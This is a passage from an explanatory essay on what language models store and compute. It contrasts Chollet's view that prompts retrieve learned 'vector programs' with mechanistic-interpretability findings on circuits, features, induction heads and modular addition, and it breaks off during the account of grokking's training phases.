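# What computations language models store: learned functions, circuits and rules

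## What a language model stores and how its computations can be described

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure rather than programming the model's abilities by hand, and training sets billions of numbers inside the network. The trained model can translate, write code and recall facts, but nobody has a specification of how it does so. Researchers disagree about how to describe what training produces, partly over terminology, so it helps to define the parts of the network and a few terms before weighing the evidence.

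For example, a capable model continues the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" with "Lima". Research in this area often uses capitals as a test case, and *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) includes all three pairs in its world-capitals task.

### Training, weights and activations

Training adjusts the network to predict the next token in a passage of text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next. It is close to 0 if that probability was nearly 100 per cent, and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The training procedure shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Passages about Peru are easier to predict for a network in which "Peru" and "Lima" are connected, so training pushes towards that connection even though no step defines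 what a capital is. Developers usually add further rounds of training, on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers, and these change the same numbers.

Training sets a network's weights, and an ordinary prompt doesn't change them. When the network receives a prompt, it computes next-token probabilities from the tokens. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew on every run. No activation about Peru exists before someone types "Peru", so whatever allows the model to produce "Lima" must be in the weights. Strictly speaking, only the weights store anything. Most experiments in this field, however, measure or alter activations, which show how the weights respond to one particular prompt, so researchers still have to infer what the weights contain.

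### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the architecture in a way that suits the study of its inner workings. They compared their aim to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at each token position then passes up through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 96 in GPT-3). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. If h is the stream entering a layer, the layer does this, leaving out some rescaling:

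h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any point the stream is the original token vector plus the sum of what earlier layers added. We can therefore ask how much one component contributed to "Lima".

The attention step, Attn, consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, converts the match scores into shares that sum to one, and uses those shares to blend information from these positions and add it to the current one. Separate weights determine which positions the head draws from and what it copies from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position, applies a non-linear function to each entry, shrinks the vector back to its original size, and adds the result to the stream.

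In the example, the prediction comes from the vector at the last arrow. That arrow is the same token whatever the country, so only attention heads can bring information about Peru to it.

### Function, algorithm and mechanism

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how it is computed. For example, "country to capital" maps Peru to Lima and Kenya to Nairobi. Anyone can test whether a model computes this function by prompting it with countries, without looking inside the model. But a model that computes "country to largest city" would give the same answers for France, Japan and Peru. Telling the two functions apart requires a country like Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney.

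An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, and different algorithms can compute the same function. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might have memorised "Austin" as the continuation, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used both routes together. They also tested the model's features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of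 the prompts they tried, so this result shows that two-step computation happens but not how common it is.

A mechanism is the set of interacting parts of the network that carries out a computation. Describing the mechanism in the example means identifying which heads and MLP layers produce "Lima", and at which position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and records its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the activations and the weights that produce them.

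*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) gives a fairly detailed account of how GPT-2 small recalls a country's capital. The researchers ran the model on 225 prompts, made from 15 countries and 15 wordings such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". At each layer, they decoded the residual stream at the last position as if it were the final output. The country's name became visible at layer 9 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads, one in each of those layers, did most to carry the country's name to the last position. The MLP layer in layer 10 then added a vector that shifted the residual stream away from the country and towards the capital.

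One of the two heads produces some capitals by itself, so the work is not split cleanly between heads that fetch and an MLP that looks up. The evidence for the MLP's role also depends on a decomposition that the researchers fitted. In the two-dimensional plane of country and capital, the MLP's raw output aligned only loosely with the direction from country to capital (a cosine similarity of 0.36, where 1 is perfect alignment). The similarity rose to 0.95 after they subtracted the part of the output that only rescales what was already in the stream.

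### In-context learning

The example prompt shows two pairs and leaves the model to continue the pattern, without mentioning capitals. Performing a task shown by examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. On the country-to-capital task in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), three models reached accuracies between 0.76 and 0.82 when the prompt contained examples. Given only the country, two of them scored 0.00 and the third 0.21.

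Since the weights stay fixed, the difference between those scores must come entirely from the activations. The examples might supply knowledge of the mapping, or they might only indicate which mapping the prompt calls for. In GPT-2 small, the second explanation fits better, at least for capitals. Lv and colleagues found that largely the same heads mattered with zero, one or two examples. Without examples, the model tended to continue "the capital of X is" with safe words such as "not". Adding examples raised the probability of the capital's name, which also emerged a layer earlier. However, the model had already seen these facts in training, which favours the second explanation. The result might differ for a task with no counterpart in the training text.

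### Activation patching

A component can carry information about Peru that nothing later in the network uses, so observation alone does not settle which parts matter. Researchers therefore intervene. In activation patching they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the capitals prompt goes as follows:

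1. Run the model on "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", but at one chosen place, say the residual stream at the "Peru" position as it enters layer 5, write in the saved vector from the "Kenya" position.
3. Let the run finish, and compare the probabilities of "Lima" and "Nairobi".
4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

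If the model answers "Nairobi", the answer has followed the swapped vector. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, ran essentially this test on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with prompts of the form "The capital of Peru is". They took the country's vectors from a run that asked about something other than the capital, so the transplant carried the country but not the request for its capital. The answer followed the new country about 97% of the time. Transplanting the vectors for the relation ("capital") worked about 94% of the time. They compare the country to the argument of a function and the relation to its body, and on these prompts the two can be separated cleanly. However, they used only prompts the models already answered correctly, and they scored only the first token of the answer.

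The direction of the swap changes what a result means. Copying an activation from a run about the wrong country into a run about the right one tests whether the overwritten activation was necessary for the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the copied activation is sufficient to restore the answer. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If the answer depends on two components working together, restoring only one won't restore the answer. If either component is enough, breaking one won't change the answer, and a researcher who tries only that experiment will wrongly conclude that the component has no role.

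Both complications occur in real models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each fact, they located the layer by which processing at the entity's position (the country, in the capitals case) was complete. Replacing the entity's vectors from that layer onward with another entity's broke the answer in more than 94% of cases. But when all the earlier vectors came from the wrong entity, supplying the finished vector to all later layers restored the answer in only about 56% of cases in Llama and 44% in Qwen. The remaining facts also needed vectors from earlier layers. For roughly 80% of the facts, they found a second set of layers that produced the same answer. A single network can therefore have more than one mechanism for computing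 the same function on the same input, though they leave open whether a model ever uses the second one without intervention.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two runs. Swapping Peru for Kenya finds the parts that process which country is named. It cannot find the parts that make the answer a capital, or a city at all, because the answer is a capital in both runs. One could look for those parts by keeping Peru and changing the examples, for instance to "France → euro, Japan → yen".

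### Three things "generalisation" can mean

Arguments about language models often turn on whether they generalise, and people use the word for achievements of very different size.

The most modest is handling new inputs to a known task. Capitals are a poor test of this because "Lima" can't be deduced from "Peru", so a model that wasn't trained on the fact can only guess. Reversing the letters of a word is a better test, since a procedure that works on old words also works on new ones. With facts, the new element is more often the wording, and a change in wording can be enough to make a model fail. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a small model, Pythia-410M, had learned facts about countries from plain statements. When the prompt took the form of a list, it produced none of the answers exactly. Patching in the last-position vector from a run on the statement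 form restored about 95% of them, while patching at the country's token restored none. Last-position patching worked even at the bottom of the network, where the vector is just the embedding of the prompt's final token and can't contain any information about the country. The facts were therefore already in the weights, but the list form failed to trigger their retrieval.

A model might be able to do two tasks separately but fail at a new combination of them. To complete "France → siraP, Japan → oykoT, Peru →", for example, it must name the capital and then reverse the spelling, giving "amiL". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses the term compositional generalisation for the ability to "systematically recombine previously learned elements" to get new inputs right.

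*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses artificial operations on strings of letters to specify exactly how a test task differs from the training tasks. One operation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on, so that APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. A test can then repeat the trained operations, combine them in a new way, mix trained with untrained ones, or use only untrained ones. Even when all the operations are untrained, the alphabet and format are still familiar. The term "out of distribution" therefore means little unless one states how the task differs from the training data. Nobody can survey all the training text of a commercial model, so the claim that a task is wholly new to it usually rests on argument.

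### The question

François Chollet, an AI researcher, holds that the weights contain a great many learned functions and that a prompt selects one of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability describe circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that each carry out an identifiable computation. Some of what they have found looks more like a collection of small rules than an algorithm. Both descriptions could be correct, at different levels of explanation. For example, a model asked for the capital of Peru could apply a country-to-capital function by using an attention head to move "Peru" to the last position and an MLP layer to turn it towards "Lima".

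A description of a model's computation can be true without explaining much about the model's behavior. "Country to capital" was a true description of what Pythia-410M did with statements, but a reader could not have predicted from it that the model would fail on lists. A record of every multiplication in the run that ends in "Lima" would also be true, but it would not help a reader predict what the same model does with Australia.

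## The view that a prompt selects one of many learned functions

*How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) compares a language model to a database that stores facts and, perhaps mainly, millions of programs. In this comparison, a prompt works like a search query that retrieves one of the programs. Chollet called the comparison "only a mental model" and ran no experiments to support it.

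### From word arithmetic to vector programs

The account starts from word2vec, a small network that came out of Google in 2013. It learns one vector for each word by predicting which words appear near each other in text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, showed that simple arithmetic on such vectors can answer analogy questions. To find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", one computes

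x = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman)

and looks for the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of x. The answer is "queen", a result they credited to earlier work. Capitals behave in the same way. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), v(Madrid) − v(Spain) + v(France) comes out closer to v(Paris) than to any other word. The method was far from reliable, though. One of the 2013 models got 55% of questions about meaning right (capitals, currencies, family relations) and 59% of questions about grammar.

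Chollet calls the difference v(woman) − v(man) a "gender vector". Adding it to the vector for a male noun gives a point near the female equivalent, so it acts as a function from male nouns to female ones. Other "magic vectors" turn singulars into plurals, or wild animals into the closest pet. Nobody trained word2vec to do this. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect from the statistics of which words occur together. It also notes that the effect persists when researchers remove all the word pairs in a relation, such as king–queen and man–woman, from the training text, so the gender vector can't be just a memorised list of pairs.

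However, the arithmetic is weaker than the famous example suggests. The standard code excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed this restriction, and accuracy on the 2013 test questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the model returned a word from the question, for example completing "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". For plural nouns, *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) cites a finding that taking the nearest neighbour of the singular gets 70% right and that the arithmetic improves on this by only 10%. The shift usually points in the right direction but is often too small to reach another word by itself.

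Chollet's argument relies only on the claim that useful functions can appear as a by-product of arranging words in a space. He then says that large language models do the same with much richer functions. Word2vec adds the same gender vector to every word, which severely limits what it can compute. For example, adding one fixed vector can't both turn "king" into "queen" and turn "queen" back into "king", because adding it twice moves a word twice as far instead of returning it. A transformer layer also adds a vector, in this case to the residual stream, but that vector depends on what the stream already contains. With dozens of such layers, a model can compute functions that treat different inputs quite differently.

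Chollet calls these functions vector programs. A vector program is a highly non-linear function from the model's space of internal vectors to itself. Chollet distinguishes it from a Python program, whose symbolic statements run one after another. The term doesn't specify which algorithm computes the function or which parts of the network carry it out.

He loosely sketches why transformers should resemble word2vec. He writes that attention gives more weight to tokens whose vectors are already close, and so pulls related tokens closer together from layer to layer. But an attention head transforms the vectors with learned weights before comparing them, so it can connect an arrow with a country's name even though the two tokens have nothing in common. The essay also gives the MLP layers no particular role, whereas Lv and colleagues found that an MLP layer in GPT-2 small played a large part in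 turning a country into its capital. The claim about stored functions could still be true despite these faults in the proposed mechanism.

### Program keys and inputs

Chollet's main example is the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", followed by a poem. He divides it as follows:

- The program key is "rewrite this in the style of". It points to a location in the space of programs.
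- The program inputs are "Shakespeare" and the poem.

The model outputs the result of running the program on those inputs. Earlier in the essay, however, he writes the same program as write_this_in_style_of_shakespeare, with the author in the function's name and the poem as the only input. The two versions are mathematically interchangeable, since fixing the author turns a function of author and poem into a function of the poem alone. They differ as claims about what the weights contain. A model with one general program might imitate an obscure poet from a description of the style, while a model with a separate program for each author would have no program for that poet to retrieve.

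The essay gives no method for separating a prompt's key from its input. Experiments can sometimes do this, as when Wang and Xu separated the relation "capital" from a country, but it seems much harder for a style.

The idea that prompts locate existing abilities is older than Chollet's essay. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, left open whether examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or help it recognise one from training. It suggested that tasks fall on a spectrum between the two. The model might learn to unscramble words from the prompt, but its ability to translate must come from training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3 often isn't learning from the examples, and that their main function is "task location". Much like Chollet's program key, the "signifier" they describe is a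 pattern in the prompt that keys the intended behaviour and calls functions the model has already learned.

Their evidence came from translating French into English with two versions of GPT-3. They compared the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper with two of their own. One labels the French sentence "French:" and leaves a blank after "English:". The other presents the translation as the work of a "masterful French translator". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better).

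| Prompt format | Examples in prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: / English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, a better format with no examples scored higher than the original format with ten. On the smaller model, only the "masterful translator" prompt did, and only slightly. Adding one example to the "French: / English:" prompt lowered the score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and concluded that the model had treated the example as part of a continuous story and carried its content into the translation.

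These results are good evidence that examples can serve to identify a task. But translation, like naming capitals, is a favourable case, because nobody could learn French from ten sentences. Even here, many examples may add something, since the GPT-3 paper reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, above every score in the table. (Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun that condition, and most of their reruns of the others scored below the published figures.)

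They proposed a sharper test but left it for future work. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation and had instead written another French sentence or a row of blanks. If examples only locate the task, removing these failures from the scores should make its performance with no examples nearly equal to its performance with 64.

### A continuous store

Chollet describes the model's store as continuous and interpolative. He calls it continuous because a small move in the vector space changes the meaning only a little, and interpolative because a point between two others has a meaning in between. An ordinary database, by contrast, holds separate entries, and a query either matches one or it doesn't.

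Chollet applies both properties to programs as well as to words. The prompt "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of x" points to a location near that of "rewrite this in the style of x", and the program there behaves similarly but not identically. Prompt engineering means trying different wordings to search neighbouring programs for the one that performs best. A user can therefore get more out of the store than training put in, though not all of it will be accurate. He attributes both generalisation and hallucination (confident false output) to interpolation. Interpolation might work better for some things than others. For example, it can produce a style halfway between Shakespeare's and Emily Dickinson's, but there is no capital city halfway between Lima and Quito.

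Despite this flexibility, Chollet thinks that such a store supports only local generalisation, a term from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to the definition reproduced in *llm discussions good read* (2024), a system generalises locally if it can handle new points from a known distribution, for a single task or a well-defined set of tasks. This includes applying the Shakespeare program to a new poem, but not handling a kind of task that isn't closely related to any in training.

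Chollet gave his reason in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that training fits a very large curve to data, and that a curve is reliable only where the data are dense. For example, a curve fitted to a year of temperature readings can fill in a missing day but may be wildly wrong about the following year. Chollet contrasts this with discrete program search, in which a computer tries combinations of basic operations until one fits the examples. The rule "move each letter thirteen places along" is a discrete program. It works on any text, however unusual, and a search might find it from one or two examples. But the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as programs get longer.

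By "interpolation", Chollet appears to mean staying on the learned curve and close to regions that the training data cover well. In the strictest sense, a new point is an interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. That sense can't apply here, because networks often do well on new samples outside the hull. *Trying to Make Sense of Neural Network Generalization* (2021) points out that in high-dimensional spaces new samples almost surely fall outside it, for raw data and internal vectors alike. The looser sense would be a fair reading of Chollet's remarks about dense sampling, but it leaves "local" without a definite limit, because he gives no way to measure how far a prompt is from the training data.

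Chollet told Patel that a model has a fixed number of parameters and must compress what it learns, so it mostly stores reusable pieces of programs. Training expresses each new program, where possible, in terms of pieces the model already has. A program for imitating Shakespeare might share parts with programs for recognising verse or producing archaic vocabulary. Chollet said larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples because they have more pieces to build on. He agreed with Patel that this is generalisation, but it happens during training, while the weights can still change. His doubts are about how much a model can build after it receives the prompt.

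### Fetching a program and synthesising one

Patel pressed Chollet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models were already scoring about 95%. In one problem, a class has 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are another age. The solution is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought that solving this takes reasoning. Chollet replied that it depends on the definition of reasoning. A model could recognise a familiar kind of problem, retrieve a template for it ("take the fractions of the total and subtract them"), insert the new numbers and run it. He is willing to call that reasoning, but he distinguishes it from synthesis, which is building a new program from existing pieces when no stored program fits.

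In other remarks from 2024 he used the example of solving the equation ax + b = c. Most people learned a procedure for this at school and reapply it. Someone who knew only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division could also solve it, but would first have to invent the procedure. Both might write down the same correct steps, so to tell whether a solver reapplied the procedure or invented it, one has to know what they had learned before.

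Chollet tried to control for this with ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each puzzle is supposed to be new. Chollet argued that the models of the time had plenty of the relevant knowledge and could read the grids well enough, since after training on puzzles they did fine on small variations of them. He concluded that they failed on the rest because the puzzles were unfamiliar. He acknowledged that the control was imperfect, because some puzzles resembled each other and others might have had counterparts online.

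Patel's main objection was that fetching and synthesis lie on one spectrum. He argued that people also drill algebra for years before they can use it freely, and nobody says they have merely memorised it. He suggested that the middle layers of a transformer might themselves search for and combine programs. Chollet answered "Possibly. Why not?", but said that a model with this ability should manage ARC, whose solutions are very short programs. Patel later raised the idea that intelligence is just memory with many levels of association, and that the brain also works by querying the right circuit. Chollet agreed that the brain does this, said "It's a matter of degree", and agreed that language models cover the earliest part of the spectrum.

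This substantial concession became clearer in a discussion of Jack Cole's small language model, which had reached 35% on ARC by training briefly on each test puzzle before answering it. Chollet described this as a form of program synthesis in which the model makes shallow combinations of millions of stored pieces, whereas conventional program search makes deep combinations of perhaps 100 to 200 basic operations. He called the two approaches "the same thing, just different ends of the spectrum". So fetching and synthesis differ largely in how deeply a system can recombine what it has stored.

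Patel and Chollet still disagreed about whether larger models move along that spectrum. Patel thought models were acquiring more general abilities as they grew. Chollet said that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but the same degree of generalisation, and that a fitted curve couldn't generalise much further without some added form of search.

Chollet's estimate of what models can do has since changed more than the distinction has. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he kept "memorize, fetch, apply" as a description of earlier models but credited OpenAI's o3 with recombining programs by searching through written chains of reasoning. In March 2026, discussing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, he still told Fast Company that models had "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time" (*A top AI researcher explains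 the limitations of current models*). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) quoted him as saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted.

### What the account predicts

**Sensitivity to wording.** If a prompt is the address of a learned program, then two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead to different programs. Chollet notes that replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase" adds no information about the task, yet can change the quality of the result. The translation scores above fit this view well, but other accounts also predict that wording matters. Reynolds and McDonell explained their results by the fact that a model predicts text, and wording affects which continuation is likely. After "Translate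 French to English:" and a French sentence, another French sentence is a plausible continuation, but after the label "English:" it is not. Their explanation gives some guidance on which prompt will work better, whereas under Chollet's the user has to find out by trial.

The store's continuity also suggests that small changes in a prompt should usually have small effects. Pythia-410M, which got facts right as statements but couldn't produce them in a list, looks like a counterexample. One could reply that a list is far from a statement in the model's space, but that requires a measure of distance that doesn't depend on whether the model failed.

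**Failure on rare variants of common tasks.** A model that has stored particular cases of a procedure should do well on common cases and badly on rare ones, even if the rare ones are no harder. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well on both, so this prediction is more informative than the one about wording. Chollet said that models could solve the Caesar cipher only for common shifts, and he has made a similar claim about adding numbers. A fair test would compare variants that need the same number of steps but differ in how often they appear in training text. Even then, a gap in accuracy would show that familiarity matters, but not that the model stores a separate program for each case.

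A curve needs dense samples, so on this view a model should need many examples of each kind of task. The publisher Manning, summarising a chapter of Chollet's textbook, makes this point about deep learning in general, which it says generalises by interpolating over well-sampled data. In the interview, Chollet gave the example that Cole's model trained on millions of generated ARC puzzles, while a young child can solve many ARC puzzles with no practice.

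Patel offered a counterexample. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it, although the language was not in its training data. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a template from its training data. He may be right, since the training text describes many other languages and their grammars. In that case, the prediction concerns the training data behind the template, and a model can learn a new task from very little data if it has a close enough template.

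## The view that the weights implement circuits built from features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the network computes its functions, which Chollet's account leaves out. They hold that training produces identifiable mechanisms in the weights, and that people can, at least in favourable cases, work out what these mechanisms compute by examining their parts and how they connect.

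### Features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated the position as three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons (the individual non-linear units) in a layer.
- Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can study and understand in detail.
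- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." Its evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of the network's neurons respond to curves of a particular orientation. Each receives input from neurons in an earlier layer that respond to smaller pieces of curve. The weights on these connections are strongly positive along the shape of the larger curve for pieces that run in the same direction, and negative for pieces that run the opposite way. The later neuron therefore responds when small pieces line up to form a larger curve.

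To check this reading, researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. This is a demanding test because knowing that a neuron is labeled a "curve detector" isn't enough to work out the weights. Olah and colleagues also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

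The evidence for the third claim was much weaker, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen a few simple features, such as curve detectors, form in several vision models. They thought that if the claim was false, research on circuits could continue but would have to focus on a handful of important models.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

A single neuron is often a poor unit of analysis because it can respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

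Olah and colleagues traced one case of this mixing in InceptionV1, which has a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish which was present.

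A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat.

If this is correct, researchers have to find the feature directions before they can study circuits. The usual tool is a sparse dictionary. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates each activation vector x as

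x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Its training penalises both the error in this approximation and the use of many non-zero coefficients, so only a few directions are active on a given token. Researchers read the passages on which a direction is most active and give it a label such as "Texas". According to Barez and colleagues, this method was extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

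A list of features at each layer doesn't explain how the network computes each layer's features from those of the layer before. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that a typical feature combines very many MLP neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so a circuit traced through those neurons is too large to understand. They explored transcoders, which also use sparse features but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder can replace the layer, and the connections between features are then much simpler.

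### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism in language models needs no dictionary, because attention heads carry it out. Suppose that a text contains the nonsense words "vorp dax" and that "vorp" appears again later. Most language models will now predict "dax". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads produce this prediction:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into every position. The vector at "dax" now contains the information that "vorp" came just before it.
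2. At the second "vorp", a head in a later layer compares the current token with this copied information at all earlier positions. The best match is at "dax".
3. The later head therefore draws mostly on the "dax" position. It copies the identity of that token to the current position, which raises the probability of "dax" as the next token.

The second head, called the induction head, uses the first head's output, so it must be in a later layer. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs but not in one-layer ones. The procedure works for any two tokens, which a table of common word pairs couldn't do, so induction heads are a good example of a learned algorithm in the strict sense.

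Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They used the term to mean predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones, which is broader than performing a task from examples. They measured this improvement by subtracting a model's average error on the 50th token from its average error on the 500th. They tracked 34 transformers during training, and every model with more than one layer went through a short early period in which induction heads formed and most of the improvement appeared. Changing the architecture to shift when induction heads could form also shifted when the improvement appeared. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the improvement.

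Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models with MLP layers was mainly correlational. Most tasks that people give to models also require more than copying. In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", an exact induction head at the last arrow would promote "Paris" and "Tokyo", because those words followed the earlier arrows. "Lima" isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads perform a looser version in which, after A has been followed by B, a token *similar* to A predicts a token similar to B. On the capitals prompt, such a head might indicate that a capital city comes next, but some other mechanism would still have to supply "Lima".

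The reward for induction may not fully explain why these heads form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained a model without any reward for predicting tokens that induction could predict, and the heads still tended to attend to the token after an earlier match, though less strongly. In a follow-up, the researchers took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and patched it into a network with random weights. This raised the highest matching score among the random network's heads from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads may therefore tend slightly towards this pattern before training, and other uses of previous-token information may strengthen it.

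### Addition on a circle

The most complete description of a learned algorithm comes from a toy model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113). They chose this task because it is simple enough to analyse fully. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, with no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 5 comes after 4.

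Clock arithmetic works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees on the clock face, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. Adding the angles therefore gives the remainder without a separate step.

The network does this with sines and cosines. In radians, the angle for a number a is wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The network's first step turns each input token into the sine and cosine of its angle. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these together to obtain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as

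cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The last step gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a+b−c))

This score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores cos(360°) = 1, while 8 scores cos(180°) = −1. But 3 scores about 0.87, which is close to the correct answer's score, and with 113 numbers on the circle, the scores of neighbouring answers would be much closer. The network separates them more clearly by using five values of w at once, like five clocks that turn at different speeds. If we simply add the five cosines that Nanda and colleagues identified, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

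Several tests support this description. A sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formulas' values raised the error by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, so the parts that the description left out had been adding noise.

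In this case, researchers can give the function (addition modulo 113), the algorithm (adding angles) and the mechanism (which weights compute which sines and cosines). *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes other small networks that use a different algorithm, nicknamed "Pizza", for the same task. Ordinary addition in a language model looks different from both.

The same network showed an odd pattern during training, known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%.

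Knowing the algorithm allowed the researchers to measure what happened in between. They repeatedly removed the five key frequencies from the partly trained network's output and checked how much its performance on the *training* pairs suffered. They distinguished three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400. Removing the key frequencies made little difference, so the network was relying on something else.
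- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. Removing them did more and more damage, although accuracy on new pairs had barely moved.
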